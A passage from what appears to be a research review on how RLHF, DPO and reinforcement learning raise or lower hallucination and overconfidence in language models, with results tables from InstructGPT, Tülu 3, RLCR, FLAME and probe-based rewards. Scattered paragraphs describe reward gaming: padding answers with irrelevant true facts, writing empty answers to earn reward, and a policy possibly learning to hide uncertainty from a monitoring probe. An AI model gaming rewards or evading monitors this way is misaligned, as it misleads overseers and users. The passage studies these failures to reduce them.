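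| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions but only 1.1 right ones. Moving it from 50% to 75% removed more right answers (6.1) than wrong ones (3.6). The second result is roughly what the theory predicts. If the model withholds answers in which it is 50% to 75% confident, between half and three quarters of them should have been right, and about 63% were.

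Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best because it gives the highest truthfulness score, which they calculate as right answers minus wrong ones. That calculation builds in the same 50% threshold. With a penalty of 3 for each error, the three models would score −23.0, −1.6 and 3.1, and the most cautious one would score highest.

No single threshold suits every use, because a wrong answer does little harm in a pub quiz but can kill if it's about a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which a developer can't work out for every question and user. This is another reason to put the threshold in the prompt. A model trained with one fixed penalty has learned one level of caution, and the TruthRL experiments don't show whether it would adjust if a user asked for another.

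### How training changes confidence

A model can adjust to different needs only if it has a usable estimate of its own accuracy, and reinforcement learning can distort that estimate. The best-known example is GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI published charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, comparing the probability the model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards.

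Part of this comes from the reward, even if the feedback is accurate. If the evidence available to a model makes A right 60% of the time and B 40%, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the model instead gets a reward of 1 for each right answer, its average reward is highest when it always says A. It is then right 60% of the time, compared with 52% if it sampled from the original probabilities, but its probability for A has risen from 60% to 100%. Its probabilities no longer distinguish answers that are almost certain from answers that are only more likely than the alternatives. A drift penalty would limit this change without removing the incentive for it.

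More recently, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence that models state in words. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a right-or-wrong reward and no drift penalty, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with about ten paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then asked the model for an answer and a confidence. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

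On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other tests, accuracy hardly changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The numbers after training are just what a model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer: with 63% of its answers right, its confidence would be too high by 0.37. The apparent improvement on HotpotQA thus came from more right answers, not from more honest confidence. The base model was badly overconfident too, so in this case reinforcement learning made an existing fault somewhat worse. (GPT-4's good calibration before training concerned the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, which needn't agree with a confidence it states in words.)

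### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

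One might worry that the model would deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence, since its forecasts would then be perfect. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected score is highest, at p², when q equals p. The model therefore scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in that answer. A deliberately wrong answer scores at most 0.

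The choice of the Brier score matters because the logarithmic score, which is used in the pretraining loss, also favours honest probabilities but sets no limit on the penalty for a confident error. If it replaced the Brier score here, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. The model would earn more by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

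| Training on HotpotQA | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: right | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question it trained on, with little loss of accuracy. On other tests it halved the starting model's error, but the remaining gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy would still mislead a user. Confidence can also be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that always stated 62% confidence and was right 62% of the time would have no calibration error. With RLCR, a randomly chosen right answer on HotpotQA had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 69% of the time.

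The team also trained a separate model to predict whether the answers of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning were right. This did nearly as well, with calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests. But it requires a second large model and leaves the first as overconfident as before.

A model trained with RLCR should still give a date when asked for an unknown birthday, with a stated confidence close to zero, because RLCR doesn't teach abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that a chatbot would sound odd saying it was "1/365 certain" of a date. A developer can instead hide answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, and can set that threshold low for a quiz and high for medical questions without retraining the model.

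*RL-ARC* (2026), short for "reinforcement learning with auxiliary reasoning confidence", builds on the same reward, correctness minus the Brier score, and tries to improve calibration further without losing much accuracy. The claim-by-claim reward in *Think Through Uncertainty* suits biographies better than a reward based on one confidence for the whole text.

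## Whether feedback training raises or lowers hallucination overall

Raters who don't check facts and rewards for guessing both push a model towards inventing facts, but the model can still make fewer errors after feedback training than before. We can measure the net effect by comparing copies of the same model saved before and after each training stage. Published comparisons disagree, partly because they count different kinds of error and partly because other things besides the feedback change between stages.

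### InstructGPT, stage by stage

Commentators often cite InstructGPT as evidence that RLHF increases hallucination, whereas OpenAI presented the same models as an improvement. The two claims use different baselines. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the pretrained GPT-3 on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summaries, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Contractors found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. The rate for the model that had only had supervised fine-tuning is in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of January 2022, which pools the three model sizes:

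| | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain answers with made-up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed about four fifths of GPT-3's hallucinations on these tasks, and RLHF then more than doubled the rate. The commentators are therefore right about this measure. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the order is reversed: supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered the pooled score, and all of the improvement came from RLHF. (The announcement's 17.2% is lower than the paper's 21%. OpenAI notes that the models it released were updated versions with slightly different training, which may be the reason.)

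The three models had the same architecture and pretraining, and contractors judged them on the same kind of prompt. But GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. When a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a list of similar requests. Some of its 41% hallucination rate may reflect a failure to follow instructions, which a few thousand examples can fix.

The rise from 7.8% to 17.2% is harder to explain because the last stage changed several things at once. It added the contractors' rankings and reinforcement learning, and it also trained InstructGPT on ordinary pretraining text to keep it from losing other skills. Contractors may have preferred fuller answers, which would have given the model more chances to add unsupported details, but the team did not test this. The rates also cover only summaries, questions about a supplied text and extraction, which made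 up about 9% of the reward model's prompts, so they are weak evidence about how often the model invents facts such as birthdays.

### What changed on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Automatic graders mark each answer as true or not, and as informative or not, and "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. Ouyang and colleagues report the share of true answers and the share that were both true and informative. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough count of empty answers. These are the results for the models with 175 billion parameters:

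| | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| RLHF without pretraining text | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced false answers, but almost all of the reduction came from replacing them with empty ones. RLHF halved the remaining false answers and nearly eliminated the empty ones, so the model became more truthful while abstaining less.

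The model trained without pretraining text could still abstain when asked. When told to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, it gave false answers to 12% of the questions and true but uninformative ones to about 50%. GPT-3 followed the same instruction less well, giving false answers to 43% of the questions and uninformative ones to 34%.

RLHF seems well suited to removing misconceptions. A contractor can recognise a popular myth or look it up quickly, and the pretraining text probably contains both the myth and its correction, so the model only has to learn which one people want. TruthfulQA includes some questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the improvement over GPT-3 was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the other questions.

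The last two rows of the table are the cleanest comparison, because the only intended difference is the pretraining text. Adding this text raised the share of false answers by about 4 points in the largest model and by 25 points in the smallest, from 45% to 70%. The smallest model then did slightly worse than the smallest GPT-3, so the benefit of the feedback was evidently easy to undo in a small model.

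Low coverage may explain why InstructGPT still sometimes accepts false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe eating a sock "helps the brain to come out of its altered state". Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happens because few training prompts contained false premises. They expected that collecting more such prompts would greatly reduce the problem, but they didn't report testing this.

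### Open models with a checkpoint after each stage

Outsiders can repeat this kind of comparison only when developers release a model's intermediate versions. Tülu 3's developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and released a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each of three training stages: supervised fine-tuning on 940,000 examples, DPO, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

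In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked all four versions the same 22,267 short factual questions and took each version's most likely answer. Answers stayed at about three tokens, so changes in length can't explain the results. The researchers counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%.

| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
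|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After automatically checked rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became nearly 14 times as common. Confident right answers became almost four times as common, but their absolute increase was five times that of confident errors. Training mostly made the model more confident. A user who trusts only confident answers would get many more of them, but a larger share would be wrong. The 95% threshold is also looser than it sounds, because a three-token answer can pass with an overall probability of only 86%.

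Neither these figures nor the rest of the study shows whether the total number of errors rose. In the main results, Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 45.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.3% for the pretrained model. In a separate breakdown of the same two tests, the instruction-tuned version did better on both, scoring 42.8% against 32.1% on one and 62.1% against 48.6% on the other. The two sets of results can't both be right. The count of confident errors for the pretrained model also varies from 23 to 63 between tables, so the exact multiples are unreliable.

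In Huang and colleagues' results, the chat format seems to account for roughly half or more of the increase in confident errors, although they attribute most of it to changes in the models' weights. Pretrained Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors. The instruction-tuned version made 1,630 in its usual chat format and 864 with the same plain prompts as the pretrained model, so about half of the increase remained without the chat format. About a third remained for Qwen3-8B, and only about 15% for Llama 3 8B. Training may still be responsible for the part that disappeared, since a model learns during training how to behave in a chat, but comparing a chatbot with its pretrained version also means comparing two kinds of prompt.

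Confident errors were also hard to detect by asking the model again. When the researchers sampled ten new answers with some randomness, the instruction-tuned models repeated the same wrong name in 68% of cases. With pretrained models, variation among repeated answers distinguished right from wrong fairly well: a randomly chosen wrong answer varied more than a right one 78% of the time. After instruction tuning, this fell to 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

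### Why preference training makes a model more confident

The preference loss partly explains this. A pair with a single label has a loss of −log σ(gap), where the gap is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. It never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by widening the gap. If ten raters had judged the same pair and split six to four, the loss would be lowest at a gap of 0.4, and widening the gap further would increase the loss.

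Sparse labels can make a model overconfident even if no rater is biased. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. Raters' differing choices on similar comparisons limit the overconfidence, but a comparison about an obscure fact has few similar ones.

Huang and colleagues tested a version of DPO that limits how far the gap can grow when the model is uncertain. When they trained Mistral-7B for several passes through the data, this version produced up to 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO. This is better evidence than the comparison of released checkpoints because the experiment changes little besides the training objective. However, the result is about confidence, and a model can become less confident in a wrong answer and still give it.

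A model may also learn its own false answers when it trains on text it has written. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tested successive checkpoints from post-training, which covers all the stages after pretraining, on false answers that the models had produced along the way. For one Qwen3 model, the score on the 335 questions whose false answers appeared earliest rose from 66.3 to 77.0 over six checkpoints, but it also rose from 65.4 to 78.4 on 185 questions whose false answers had not yet appeared. At least in this model, something other than repetition must account for much of the increase.

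### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models largely with automatically checked rewards, so a rise in hallucination in these models can't simply be blamed on human raters. In the Tülu comparison, the final stage, which used such rewards, added 3.3 confident right answers and 1.0 confident wrong ones per 100 questions. Nearly a quarter of the additional confident answers were wrong, a higher share than after either of the earlier stages.

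Researchers disagree on whether such training increases hallucination overall. Hu, Gu and colleagues survey both sides in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They report that Yao and colleagues, in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with checked rewards could reduce hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng, whose comparison of released models appeared earlier, concluded that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after supervised fine-tuning.

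DeepSeek-R1's developers used both training stages, yet it did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on Li and Ng's tests. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that complete training reduces hallucination. The findings may disagree because the tests measure different skills, such as recognising a misconception and recalling an obscure name. The choice of models could also explain the disagreement, because released models differ in more than their training stages.

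Other work in the survey suggests why supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning might do better than supervised fine-tuning alone. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model new ways to reason but can make it worse at questions unlike its training examples. Reinforcement learning then repairs some of that damage, unless the model has overfitted badly. These results mostly concern reasoning problems, so applying them to factual recall is a guess.

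The survey also describes evidence that reinforcement learning adds little new ability in some settings and instead concentrates probability on answers the model could already produce. When researchers allow many attempts per problem, the pretrained model catches up with the reasoning model. This concentration helps with mathematics problems because the user is more likely to get the right answer on the first attempt. When the model does not know a person's birthday, however, it has no right answer to favor, so concentrating probability only makes it give the same wrong date more consistently.

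A study in the same survey found that longer reasoning does not reliably improve factual accuracy either. This agrees with HalluHard, where GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions went up and down as its reasoning effort increased.

But a model can be trained to reason without guessing so often. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than the older o4-mini, mainly because it abstained more often. Both are reasoning models, so OpenAI must have changed something else, most likely including how it rewarded abstention.

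### How training can raise and lower hallucination at once

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, 20 about common misconceptions and 80 about obscure facts, and the model can answer half of the obscure ones. Feedback training corrects most of the misconceptions but also trains the model to avoid saying "I don't know", because users dislike that answer.

| | Before training | After training |
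|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 20 misconceptions | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong on 80 obscure facts | 20 | 35 |
| Abstained on 80 obscure facts | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong on all 100 questions | 32 | 39 |

On a test of misconceptions, the error rate would fall from 60% to 20%, while on a test of obscure facts it would rise from 25% to 44%. The overall error rate depends on the mix of questions. In this example it rises by 7 percentage points, but with 50 questions of each kind it would fall from about 43% to 32%.

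Longer answers can also make hallucination fall by one measure and rise by another. If a model used to make five claims per answer with 10% of them false, and now makes twelve with 8% false, its accuracy per claim has improved, but the average answer contains nearly twice as many false claims (0.96 instead of 0.5). This is better for a reader who checks one claim at random but worse for one who relies on the whole answer.

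In the TruthRL experiments, RLHF increased errors on most tests when Llama answered from memory but reduced them on every test when it had retrieved documents. Wu and colleagues found that training on ordinary preferences reduced factual errors when both the model and the raters had the relevant passages. Feedback training therefore seems more likely to reduce hallucination when the evidence is available, and more likely to increase it when a model has to answer from memory.

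InstructGPT's closed-domain results don't fit this pattern, because RLHF increased made-up information even though the source text was in the prompt. The source text can't help much if raters don't check the answer against it, or if they prefer answers with attractive additions.

Researchers also measure the effect of feedback training against different baselines. If the baseline is the pretrained model, much of the gain may come from learning to attempt the task. Using the supervised model comes closer to isolating the effect of preferences, but that model may already have learned to state facts it doesn't know. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the usual combination of supervised training and RLHF often leads to more false facts. They trace part of the problem to supervised training on unfamiliar text, which a developer would miss by changing only the RLHF stage.

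### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons varies both the amount and the quality of human feedback while holding the rest of the training constant. In a suitable experiment, two groups of raters would judge the same pool of prompts and answers. One group would work quickly and without help, and the other would have search tools and enough time to check each claim. The researchers would then train separate copies of the same supervised model on, say, 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 preference pairs from each group, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on both well-known and obscure subjects.

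Experiments have to vary the amount and quality of feedback independently, because more feedback could have opposite effects at different levels of quality. If raters favour assertive answers but catch enough errors to outweigh that preference, more labels help the reward model learn the right ranking. If they catch too few, more labels make it more likely to learn the wrong one. An experiment with only one group of raters could therefore show either benefit or harm from extra feedback, and the result might not hold for other raters.

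Aouad and colleagues came closest to this design. They varied the number of comparisons and repeated the experiment with noisier labels, which separated the effect of feedback quantity from that of one kind of feedback quality. But a larger reward model replaced the human raters, the noise was random rather than favouring confident falsehoods, and they measured general quality rather than factual error. Kang and colleagues measured factual error and changed which answers the reward model learned from, but a program supplied the labels. Wu and colleagues used human raters and checked facts, but they compared two types of feedback without varying the amount.

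Cost is an obstacle. The students who checked claims for HalluHard took about five minutes per claim. At that speed, careful raters would need 100 minutes to compare two biographies with ten claims each, or 50,000 hours for 30,000 pairs. At the £13 an hour that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers earned, this would cost £650,000. Comparing 30,000 pairs of short factual answers with one claim each would cost about £65,000, and probably less, because a birthday should take less time to check than the research papers those students were reading.

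## Training on checked facts instead of unchecked preferences

Careful rating is expensive mainly because raters have to find evidence for every claim. A developer can reduce that work by giving them the evidence or a list of suspected errors. A program can also look up the facts and judge the claims in place of the raters.

### Helping raters check

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) answered questions using a web browser and learned from contractors' demonstrations and comparisons. It showed the contractors passages from pages it had visited, so they could check an answer without searching themselves.

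DeepMind's GopherCite, the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), used a program to confirm that each quotation appeared word for word in its source, and human raters to judge whether the quotation supported the answer. A reward model trained on these ratings then helped to choose among several answers and to train the language model. It also let GopherCite abstain when it had little confidence in an answer.

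This check rules out invented quotations, but a model can still pass it by accurately quoting a page that is wrong. If a website gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 15 June, an answer that quoted it would pass the program's check and satisfy the rater. A rater who sees only the passage the model chose also can't tell whether other sources disagree.

Quotations are little help in finding bugs in code. To help raters find them, OpenAI built CriticGPT, which writes critiques for raters to read. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that contractors, drawn from the group who worked on ChatGPT, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by other contractors. CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than people did. Some of the contractors lacked the technical knowledge they needed. Haste can't fully explain the difference, since the contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task.

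Critics can also report errors that don't exist. Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one and reject whichever the critic flags. If it flags both or neither, they choose the more assertive answer, which is the false one 80% of the time. If the critic flags 60% of false answers and no true ones, the false answer wins 32% of comparisons. If the critic also flags 20% of true answers, the false answer wins 43%, and if it flags more than about a third of them, the false answer wins most comparisons. Developers therefore need to measure how often a critic flags true answers as well as how often it catches false ones.

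### Preference pairs from fact-checks

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite an estimate that a professional takes nine minutes to check one biography, even with the right article to hand, and that checking 505 of them costs about $2,000. They used a program to check the facts instead and built preference pairs from its results.

Researchers had a Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. FActScore then scored each biography by the share of its claims that the person's Wikipedia article supported. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and in each pair the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer. This produced up to 13,320 pairs, less any ties, without any human judgements. They did the same with 900 questions about 150 medical conditions and then trained on the pairs with DPO.

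Another version of the method uses the model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. This measures how consistently the model answers, but not whether its answer matches the claim. If a biography called Ma a flautist and the model answered "cello" 19 times out of 20, the false claim would score 0.95.

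These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on people and conditions that were not in the training set:

| Training | Biographies: true and false claims | Biographies: share true | Medical answers: true and false claims | Medical answers: share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2, 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8, 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat version, with RLHF | 19.0, 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6, 5.5 | 63.6% |
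| Pairs from Wikipedia checks | 17.1, 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5, 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Pairs from model confidence | 11.3, 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4, 4.8 | 70.4% |

Training with Wikipedia checks cut false claims by more than half in biographies and by nearly half in medical answers, and it increased true claims. Training with the confidence scores helped less, but the improvement still suggests that the model had some internal signal of which claims were true.

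The comparison with RLHF is biased towards the new method, because Meta trained its chat model for every kind of request, while the other copies were trained only on biographies or medical answers. When Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia-based training to the chat model itself, false claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography but only from 5.5 to 5.3 per medical answer.

The models might have learned only to satisfy the checking program, so the team hired people to check answers from Llama 1 against Wikipedia. These checkers rated 58% of the facts in biographies as correct before the training on pairs and 85% afterwards. In medical answers, the share rose from 66% to 84%. The answers had therefore become more accurate, at least by Wikipedia's standard, though GPT-4 rated most of the new ones as less conversational.

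### When more accurate examples make a model less accurate

Tian and colleagues built their pairs from answers a Llama model had written from memory. It might seem better to use answers from a model that can look things up, since those are more accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried this with biographies by Llama 2 7B, and it backfired:

| Model | True claims | False claims |
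|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieved documents | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with retrieval | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO: its own more accurate biographies preferred to its less accurate ones | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO: biographies written with retrieval preferred to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 |

In the last row, the preferred biographies were more accurate on average than the rejected ones, yet training on these pairs raised false claims from 23.7 to 34.9. Lin and colleagues attribute the increase to facts the model didn't know, as in the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues. The model could imitate the style of a well-researched biography but had no documents to draw on when it wrote one itself. Every pair compared a biography from one source with a biography from the other, so DPO may also have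 reinforced other differences between the sources, such as the amount of detail.

Lin and colleagues then examined ordinary training on a wide range of requests, using Llama 2 70B. The pretrained model, shown five examples, made 13.5 false claims per biography. After fine-tuning on 3,200 answers written by people, it made 26.8, and DPO for helpfulness raised this to 35.0. But on Alpaca Fact, one of their three tests, the share of true claims rose from 38.6% to 41.6% during DPO, because the answers grew longer and gained proportionally more true claims than false ones. The model itself, not a person, scored the answers for DPO, so the result shows what a preference for helpful answers can do regardless of who judges helpfulness.

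FLAME changes both stages. It first has the model decide which requests need facts. For those, it fine-tunes on the pretrained model's own answers instead of human ones. During DPO, it adds pairs in which the answer with the larger share of supported claims wins, and drops pairs that differ greatly in helpfulness. The table gives true and false claims per answer:

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
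|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 21.1, 26.8 | 16.7, 29.0 | 21.2, 25.8 |
| Then DPO for helpfulness | 24.6, 35.0 | 22.9, 34.6 | 28.1, 26.8 |
| FLAME | 25.9, 28.5 | 24.1, 25.5 | 29.0, 22.2 |

On all three tests, the model trained with FLAME made more true claims and fewer false ones than the model with the usual training. A GPT-4 judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time, so the two models were about equally helpful. In biographies, the FLAME model still made slightly more false claims than the model with ordinary fine-tuning alone, and more than twice as many as the pretrained model.

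Fact-checking can also identify which sentences in a pair of answers are wrong. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains the model using only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one, so the model isn't rewarded for inventing a degree in an answer whose other nine claims are true.

### Removing misleading pairs

Developers who already have a large set of human preferences may prefer to repair it by removing mistaken labels. Suppose raters compared a true answer with a false one 100 times and chose the false one 60 times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the true answer's reward is then 0.4 lower than the false one's. If the developer finds and removes 30 of the 60 mistaken labels, the true answer wins 40 of the remaining 70 comparisons and its reward becomes 0.3 higher. Removing 30 labels at random would leave it about 0.4 lower, so the benefit depends on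 identifying which labels are mistaken.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing bad answers back to the training pairs that may have caused them. The reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, which its last layer turns into a score. For each training pair, the method subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's list, then looks for pairs whose difference is close to the bad answer's list. It adds the nearest pairs one by one until a weighted average of their differences matches the bad answer's list, or comes as close as the data allow.

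Deleting these pairs could hurt answers to other prompts. A label that favours a warm, chatty reply might mislead the model about drug doses but still be right for a birthday message. The researchers therefore run the reward model's training in reverse on the selected pairs. They then retrain the policy only on the prompts it had answered badly, with a drift penalty to protect its other answers.

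In dialogue and summarisation, this method raised the policy's win rate against the supervised model by 4 to 13 points, with GPT-4 as judge. The win rate measures GPT-4's preferences rather than the number of false statements, and a reward model had selected the bad answers. To use the method against hallucination, a developer would have to select the bad answers by checking facts.

The method would also help only with errors caused by misleading labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues distinguish these from errors caused by missing information, which they don't study. If an invented birthday scores well because no rater judged anything like it, the method will still return the nearest pairs, and reversing them could undo something useful.

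### Rewards that reflect evidence

With DPO, developers usually fix the pairs before training, so the pairs can't cover errors the policy starts making later. Reinforcement learning can check each new answer as the policy writes it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this reward for long answers:

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

F is the number of claims that web search results support, and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

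The two biographies from earlier show how much the ranking depends on the weights. Answer A has nine true claims and an invented degree, and answer B has five true claims. Without the extra terms, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.83. With λ at 0.1, A beats B by 1.05 to 1.01 because the reward for detail outweighs the penalty for the invented degree. With λ at 0.01, B stays ahead. The judge's opinion on relevance, which the researchers weighted at 0.1, can outweigh any of these gaps.

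They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six tests. Win rates are against the starting model:

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Facts only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Facts and detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
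| Facts and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The version with the best factual score gave the answers the judge liked least, because it had learned to add true statements that were barely relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model that knew little about Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely stopped this. The reward for the researchers' main model covers factual accuracy and relevance, with no separate term for detail.

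DPO on checked pairs reached almost the same share of supported claims, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. This lower win rate doesn't prove that checking answers during training is better, because the DPO pairs were chosen without considering relevance. Reinforcement learning with the facts-only reward had a win rate of 43.5%, so the relevance term accounts for most of the difference.

### Looking for contradictions instead of support

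Chen, Asai and colleagues, a different team, use the all-or-nothing reward described earlier:

r = 0 if the answer contradicts the retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise

The checking model reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, so it checks answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore. Training Qwen3-8B with this check lowered the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, averaged over two tests. A VeriScore reward lowered it to 40.6%, while training on a language model's rating of general quality raised it to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error increased that rating by only 0.1 on a scale of 10.

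After training, the model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per 100, while right answers fell from about 20 to 18. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, it got as many right as before, so training hadn't erased the facts.

Right answers and abstentions both earn 1 under this rule, so answering earns as much as abstaining, on average, only when the policy is certain to be right. The drift penalty keeps the policy from abstaining on everything. When the penalty was too weak, the policy earned rewards by writing short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

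Training had little effect on general ability. The average score on ten tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following was 61.6 before training and 62.2 afterwards. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges helpfulness, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9, but with the VeriScore reward it fell to 42.2. The researchers ended a run if any of these scores fell by more than 10%, which makes good scores more likely. The VeriScore copy's drop was well over that limit, so the two rewards may not have been compared on equal terms.

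### Activations as a reward

Checking every claim with a capable model and a search engine is slow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that FActScore needed about 52 searches per answer and took 198 seconds when it ran one step at a time, or 11 seconds when the steps ran in parallel. The paper's reward needs no searches during training because it uses checklists and reward models prepared in advance, but those must already contain the right facts.

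The model being trained can supply a signal that takes less compute, through its activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, used probes, which are small classifiers that read these activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, labeled claims in answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B, and the probes then learned to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

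When a probe flags a claim, the model being trained must keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has solved the problem. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for clear writing and staying on topic. Computing rewards this way cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had done the checking.

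Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of that reduction comes from running the probes while the model answers. The trained policy by itself produced 10% fewer, with the same number of claims per answer. Another 35 points came from the model being more careful in the rest of its answer after corrections were inserted into the text as it wrote, and 13 points came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations with the same probes and inserted corrections.

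The probes caught about 56 of every 100 hallucinations. The policy corrected about 12 of those, retracted 20 and did neither for the other 24. Around 15% of the claims the probes flagged were supported, according to Gemini's labels.

Training against a probe could teach the policy to represent its uncertainty in ways the probe can't detect. To make this harder, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could change its score only by writing different text. They found no sign of evasion over 360 training steps, but acknowledge that longer training might produce it.

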